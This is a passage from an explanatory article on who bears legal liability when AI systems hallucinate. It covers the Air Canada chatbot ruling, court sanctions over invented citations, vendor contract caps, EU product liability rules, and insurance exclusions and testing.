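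In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Moffatt had proved everything his claim required: Air Canada owed him a duty of care, the statement was misleading, the airline made it negligently, he reasonably relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

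Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot gave. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Many detection products display a link to the source beside each answer, but Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page.

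The airline presented little evidence. It did not explain how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that could document its testing might do better, since negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Business Law Today notes that the ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, so other judges need not follow it. It is also unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used a language model. If it did, a groundedness detector could have checked its answer against the bereavement page, which directly contradicted it.

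### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have far more experience with AI errors in legal filings. In the US, a lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over cases that ChatGPT had invented. By spring 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 1,000 decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material, many of them about filings by people without a lawyer.

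The later cases include firms that had approved tools, written rules or a review procedure.

| Case | What the firm had | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, February 2025 | Its own AI platform | Eight of nine cited cases did not exist, and two other lawyers signed without checking | Fines of $3,000, $1,000 and $1,000 |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, May 2025 | Specialist legal research tools, used alongside Google's Gemini | Two firms filed a brief whose citations nobody had checked | About $31,100 |
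| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | A rule requiring approval for AI research | A lawyer used ChatGPT without approval | The judge reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case |
| Sullivan & Cromwell bankruptcy filing, April 2026 | AI rules and a second review | Lawyers did not follow the rules, and the review missed the errors | The firm apologised to the court |

In *Lacey*, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. The retired judge overseeing the dispute asked about two he could not find. The lawyers then filed a corrected version without those two, but left other invented material in it. Software that repairs only the text a detector has flagged can likewise leave other errors in place.

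Looking up each citation in a case database takes minutes, needs no AI, and would probably have exposed the invented cases in all four filings. The judges did not have to assess a dedicated hallucination detector, so their rulings do not establish whether a check by one that found no problems would count as a reasonable inquiry. Such a check seems unlikely to be enough by itself, because detectors can miss a brief's misdescription of a real case, and legal research tools have often made that kind of error.

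The ruling in *Johnson* suggests that procedures can still protect an organisation. The judge sanctioned individual lawyers but not their firm, because she found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. England's High Court asked more of law firms in *Ayinde* (June 2025), warning that guidance alone is not enough and that the people who run firms must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

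### Who pays for a missed error

Suppose an AI scribe writes a double dose of a blood thinner into a clinical note, the detector misses the error, a doctor signs the note, and the patient bleeds. The patient could sue the doctor for missing the error. The hospital may be liable as the doctor's employer, and also for its own decisions if it chose the software carelessly or ignored signs that the software was failing. A claim against the vendor is harder in the US, because courts there disagree about when software counts as a product, and because the vendor can point out that the doctor was supposed to check the note.

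The hospital might then try to recover its loss from the vendor, but standard contracts make this difficult. Vendors usually promise little about the accuracy of outputs, require customers to review them and cap their own liability. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, for example, makes business customers responsible for evaluating outputs and generally limits damages to the previous 12 months' fees. Under a similar cap, a hospital that paid $200,000 a year and owed a patient $2 million could recover at most a tenth of that.

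These terms bind the hospital but not the patient, who never agreed to them. A bank's customer may have accepted the bank's own terms, but the bank has to prove what those terms are, which Air Canada failed to do with its own.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for a guaranteed hallucination rate. Pieces offered one in 2023, although its announcement did not specify what a hospital would receive if the actual rate was higher. To be useful, a guarantee needs to define a hallucination, specify who reviews the outputs and how many they review, and set a remedy. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the detector, because earlier test results may not apply to the updated software.

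### Does a detector help a firm's defence?

A firm can argue that buying a detector shows it took care. Someone suing a firm that didn't buy one could argue that this was careless, citing *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In that case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

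The same judge, Learned Hand, later compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a detector would stop 500 mistakes a month that cost a bank's customers $40 each, or $20,000 in total. If the detector costs $5,000 a month to run and its false alarms take up $12,000 of staff time, the bank would struggle to justify going without it. If the false alarms take up $30,000 of staff time, the bank would have a good reason not to use it. A claimant who makes this argument therefore needs the detector's false-alarm rate as well as its recall.

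One argument against using a detector is that its logs can become evidence against the firm. For example, a bank's logs may show that a harmful answer scored 0.58 and was released only because the bank had lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 to save staff time. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a safeguard added after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover logs from a detector that was already running at the time.

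A detector probably helps a firm that acts on its findings. Hallucinations are so well known that a bank could hardly plead ignorance of them in 2026, even without a detector. The dangerous evidence is more specific, such as a test that showed many missed errors or a run of correct warnings that staff dismissed. But a firm that avoids testing to avoid creating such records would have little to show that it took care.

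### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by a wrong dose could use it against the maker of an AI scribe, but a borrower who was quoted the wrong interest rate or a client who lost a lawsuit could not.

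Several of its rules bear on detectors:

- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. A company that supplies a detector for someone else's scribe could therefore be a defendant.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Test results that vendors now keep private could come out this way.
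- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- Manufacturers can be liable for defects introduced by updates under their control, and they cannot exclude liability to the injured person by contract.

Whether a missed hallucination makes a product defective depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider how the product was presented. A vendor that advertises near-perfect detection may therefore face a stricter standard than one that publishes its miss rate.

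Vendors could also argue that a wrong sentence in a clinical note is only information, since the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient's argument seems stronger, because a scribe's purpose is to record consultations correctly and software that invents a dose has failed to do that. Courts have not yet decided the point.

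The hospital does not become a manufacturer merely by using the software, though it might if it substantially modified the product outside the vendor's control. National law still governs claims that a hospital or doctor was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What insurers exclude and what they test

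Many older liability policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover losses from a hallucination depends on their general wording. Some insurers have begun to exclude such losses explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI.

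Under an exclusion that broad, adding a detector would not restore the cover and could remove some. If a bank employee wrote a correct letter and an AI-based checking tool changed the interest rate in it, the insurer might argue that the loss arose from the use of AI. A firm should therefore ask its insurer about the detector as well as the chatbot.

Insurers worry partly about many claims arriving at once. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, but an error shared by every copy of a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on, so they need test results.

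In the earlier example, a bank reviewed 1,000 of its passed answers and estimated that the detector missed between 210 and 1,250 hallucinations a month. If one miss in 1,000 led to a $50,000 claim, the expected loss would be between $10,500 and $62,500 a month. Reviewing 5,000 answers would narrow that range to between $19,500 and $41,000. An insurer that sees only the smaller sample has good reason to charge for the $62,500 loss, so the extra reviews could partly pay for themselves through a lower premium.

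Some insurers sell cover for model errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers claims caused by underperforming AI. Armilla first tests the system to set a baseline, and the policy pays only if performance falls below it, so the firm still bears the cost of errors it knew about at the start. A chatbot that fell from 95% correct answers to 85% might qualify, while one that had always scored 85% would not.

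The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must have safeguards against hallucinated outputs and have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months. Most of the vendors' published figures are not backed by regular outside testing. Testing every quarter should also catch some of the changes that updates cause. The standard does not set one maximum hallucination rate for all products.

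The company has mixed incentives, because it gains from certifying more customers but loses money if a certified system causes large claims. A buyer can better judge a certificate by asking for the underlying counts. If testers checked 1,000 outputs and found no hallucinations, the rule of three supports a hallucination rate below about 0.3%, and only for outputs like those tested.
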